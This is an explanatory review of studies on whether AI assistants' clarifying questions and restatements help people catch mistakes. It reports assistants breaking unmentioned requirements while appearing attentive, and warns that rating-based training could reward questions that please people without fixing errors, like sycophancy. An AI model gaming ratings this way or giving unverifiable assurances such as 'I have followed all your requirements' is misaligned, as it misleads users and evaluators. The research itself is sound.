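The researchers prepared the answers in advance. Of the three answers each person got, one met every requirement and the other two each broke one. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might get instructions for doing so, but the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. Every answer matched what the person had told the assistant, so the only mistakes were broken requirements, which people could spot by checking the answer against the list they had been given.

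| Measure | Not asked | Asked |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions were more likely to accept an answer, by about as much when it was wrong as when it was correct, though they could still tell the two apart. Questions can still help overall, because good ones prevent mistakes. If these acceptance rates held elsewhere, questions that reduced the number of wrong answers by more than a quarter would also reduce the number people accepted.

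Some of the extra acceptance was also deserved. When the assistant didn't ask, its answers used randomly chosen options, which gave people more reason to want changes. People requested changes based on personal taste in 19% of answers when it didn't ask and 11% when it did. Someone who rejected a wrong answer because they disliked the hotel may not have noticed the mistake. People named the mistake in 38% of wrong answers when the assistant hadn't asked and 30% when it had, a difference that could be due to chance.

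The clearest evidence comes from within the group that answered questions. These people named 23% of the mistakes in the parts the assistant had asked about and 37% of the mistakes in the other parts. The 37% is almost the same as the rate for people who weren't asked anything, which suggests that the questions made people less careful mainly about the topics they covered.

Unlike in everyday use, the needs in the experiment were invented, nobody had to live with the result, and each person took part in only one session. Two-thirds of the answers contained a mistake, and people might check even less with an assistant that is usually right. They might also miss other kinds of mistakes more often. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error.

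### Why an answered question feels settled

When people talk, a question asked and answered is usually good evidence of understanding. A colleague who asks whether the figures should stay in the board report has evidently thought about the request, and will probably remember the other instructions. An AI assistant can ask the same question and follow the answer, but still break one of those other instructions.

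Suppose the person also said that staff salaries must be removed from the report. The assistant asks whether to keep the figures, the person says yes, and the assistant keeps them all, including a table of salaries. The person sees that the figures are there, as agreed, and sends the report to the board.

The researchers suggest that people treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it with the assistant. People who answered its questions did report having fewer things to keep track of and less need to double-check. Of these people, 81% agreed that being asked made them trust the final answer more, though their general trust in the assistant was not clearly higher.

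Two other explanations are possible. An answer that matches someone's stated preference may look more carefully considered, whether or not a question came first. People who answered questions had already thought about the options, so they may have read faster. The experiment can't separate these effects, and the researchers think more than one probably contributed.

### Showing what the assistant understood

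An assistant can give stronger evidence of understanding if it shows how it has interpreted the request in a form the person can check. TiCoder, a programming tool introduced in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), does this with examples of what a program should produce. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes several versions of a program.
2. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the versions give different results.
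3. It shows the user one of these inputs with a possible result and asks whether the result is right.
4. It runs the programs and discards those that conflict with the user's answer.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program to find the elements that two lists share. The user confirms that [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3]. They also reject a second example, which makes clear that the program shouldn't list the same element twice.

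In a study with 15 professional programmers, people using TiCoder judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often as they did without it, and found the work less mentally demanding. The sample is small, and passing a test doesn't show that the code meets requirements the test doesn't cover. But TiCoder uses the person's answer to check the finished program, which doesn't happen with an ordinary clarifying question. The tests can also catch later changes that break something.

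Another approach is to turn the result back into a request. *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) describes a system that translates its code into a plain-language instruction that would produce the same code. The user can edit this instruction to change the result. *Co-audit* (2023) argues that breaking code into steps this way helps people who aren't expert programmers spot faulty logic. For the board report, the instruction might be "Remove repeated text and keep every figure," and reading "every figure" may remind the user of the salaries.

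A restatement can also mislead people, particularly if it reads well. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 26 people compared their own descriptions of what they needed with a language model's revisions. They rated the revisions as clearer and closer to what they meant. More experienced participants found six errors in the revisions, while less experienced ones found one. Less experienced people may miss errors because they don't recognize them, but these numbers are too small to show how much experience matters.

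Plans have the same weakness. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with AI agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. People could get involved when the agent planned a task and when it carried out the plan. This helped them fix poor plans and mistakes in execution, but it didn't make their trust match how well the agent had done. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting agents that were wrong. Getting involved also took a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions and sometimes made the plan worse.

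Together, these studies suggest that an assistant should tell people something they can check against the result. For example, "I removed the salary table on page 4 and kept the other six figures" tells them where to look, while "I have followed all your requirements" only gives them another claim to trust. *Is That Clear?* proposes marking which requirements an assistant has checked and which parts rest on assumptions, but didn't test the idea. It also warns that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make people check even less.

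### Good questions and poor ones

Asking questions can make an assistant more useful to people with needs of their own. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 130 people to discuss a health question with two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One was the standard version, and the other had been trained to ask for relevant details and displayed its questions separately from its current answer. People were more satisfied with the version that asked for details, including with how helpful it was and how well it understood their goals, but they showed no clear preference about which to use next time.

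The study measured what people thought of the conversations and didn't check whether the health information was correct. It also changed the layout and the assistant's behavior together, so the questions may not fully explain the results.

Layout matters because people can easily miss questions. In an earlier round of interviews, only one of ten participants directly answered the assistant's questions, which were often buried in long replies. One person took them for "rhetorical questions to consider."

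Poor clarifying questions can be worse than none. Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, had 89 people search the web, some with such questions and some without. For a search about Bellevue, Washington, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" A poor one asked what the person wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

| Questions during the search session | Average satisfaction (out of 5) |
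|---|---|
| None | 3.33 |
| A poor question, then another poor one | 2.97 |
| A poor question, then a good one | 3.04 |
| A good question, then a poor one | 3.28 |
| A good question, then another good one | 3.33 |

These differences are small compared with how much individual ratings varied, and some sessions count toward more than one row. Even so, good questions did no better than no questions on this measure. Showing only the good questions gave people better results with less effort than showing all of them. A separate large study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), found that good questions improved search results and satisfaction, while even middling ones did harm.

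### Effort, privacy and steering

People will answer many questions if the questions seem to help. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for a product answered an average of 11 to 21 questions. Most continued until they found the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they wanted, so a system that treats every answer as certain could rule out the right product.

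Answering questions can also require people to give up privacy. The health assistant asked one person who wanted to understand a test result, "Have you had any recent infections, surgeries or injuries?" The response could be essential to good advice, but it is sensitive information the person hadn't volunteered. Sayres and colleagues measured how relevant people found the questions, which doesn't show how much they minded answering them. At a minimum, an assistant shouldn't ask for personal information that couldn't change its advice.

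Asking less also has a drawback, because the assistant then has to infer more. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) analyze this trade-off mathematically in *When to Ask a Question*. People's preferences are often related, so a few answers can help predict the rest. But inference introduces systematic biases, which asking can reduce. An assistant that stops asking too soon can do the most harm to people whose preferences don't follow the usual pattern.

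A question can also steer the person toward an answer, especially if they haven't yet decided what they want. In the web search study, clicking a suggested answer added it to the person's search, so a misleading question could misdirect the next search. Zou and colleagues suggest this as one reason a good question didn't fully make up for an earlier poor one.

The effect may depend on who leads the conversation. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared several ways for 486 people to develop ideas with a language model. A reflective approach led by the person improved the ideas, kept them varied, and preserved people's sense that the work was their own. The task was creative, so the study is only indirect evidence about clarifying questions.

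### When users can't check the work

Checking is harder still for people who can't read what the system produces. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) studied 18 published accounts of people trying to get an AI system to fix its work, 13 of them about software. In one account, a person with no programming experience asked for an email service, and the tool also added a second login system that conflicted with the existing one. They couldn't read the code well enough to see what had gone wrong, and rebuilt the project three times in all.

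Another person, who understood only a little of the code, had told the tool to store amounts of money as whole numbers. A later version dropped this rule. They noticed because the amounts had fractions, which they could see without reading the code.

Corrections tended to work immediately when they specified a condition the result had to meet. After six written requests failed, one designer attached a sketch of the layout and got a satisfactory result within two attempts. Someone who kept pasting in error messages made no progress, because an error message describes the failure but not what a correct result would look like.

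Users therefore have to state a requirement precisely and then work out whether the system has met it. Clarifying questions help only with the first. Sato proposes a list of accepted requirements to help with both. A requirement would go on the list only when the user confirms that a result meets it, and the list would include the check that showed this. If a later version broke the requirement, the system would tell the user what had visibly changed, such as "Amounts now show fractions." The user could also edit the list and see when each requirement was added.

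None of the 12 existing tools and prototypes that Sato reviewed was documented as doing all of this, and nobody has built or tested the full design. The accounts also can't show how common these problems are, because people wrote them afterwards and those who can explain what went wrong are more likely to publish. In short tests with Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5, a requirement still held after later requests in all 23 trials that Sato could judge. But those tests used a single small file, while many problems in the accounts arose in long projects with many files.

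### Ratings that reward looking attentive

In *Is That Clear?*, both versions of the assistant gave wrong answers two-thirds of the time, but people were more satisfied with the one that asked questions. Part of that extra satisfaction was justified, because its answers fitted their preferences better. But training on these ratings would reward the assistant for asking questions and not for fixing the mistakes that people had missed. As with sycophancy, the assistant could learn to please people without helping them more.

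Treating silence as approval, as some training methods do, wouldn't solve this. In the experiment, it would have counted about 13 more of every 100 wrong answers as successes for the assistant that asked, although that assistant was no more accurate.

Ratings should still discourage plainly irrelevant questions, since people in the web search study were less satisfied after them. The greater risk is a question that sounds thoughtful but doesn't change the answer. *Is That Clear?* doesn't show how people would rate such questions, because the researchers selected questions that mattered and made sure the answers reflected people's replies.

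Developers could test this by having two assistants ask the same sensible questions but letting only one use the replies. If people rated both above an assistant that asked nothing, they would be rewarding the asking itself. Developers could also plant mistakes in some answers and count how many of the mistakes people catch. They could also score each answer against everything the person had asked for, including requirements the assistant didn't ask about. In the board example, an assistant that left the salaries in would then get no credit for asking about the figures.
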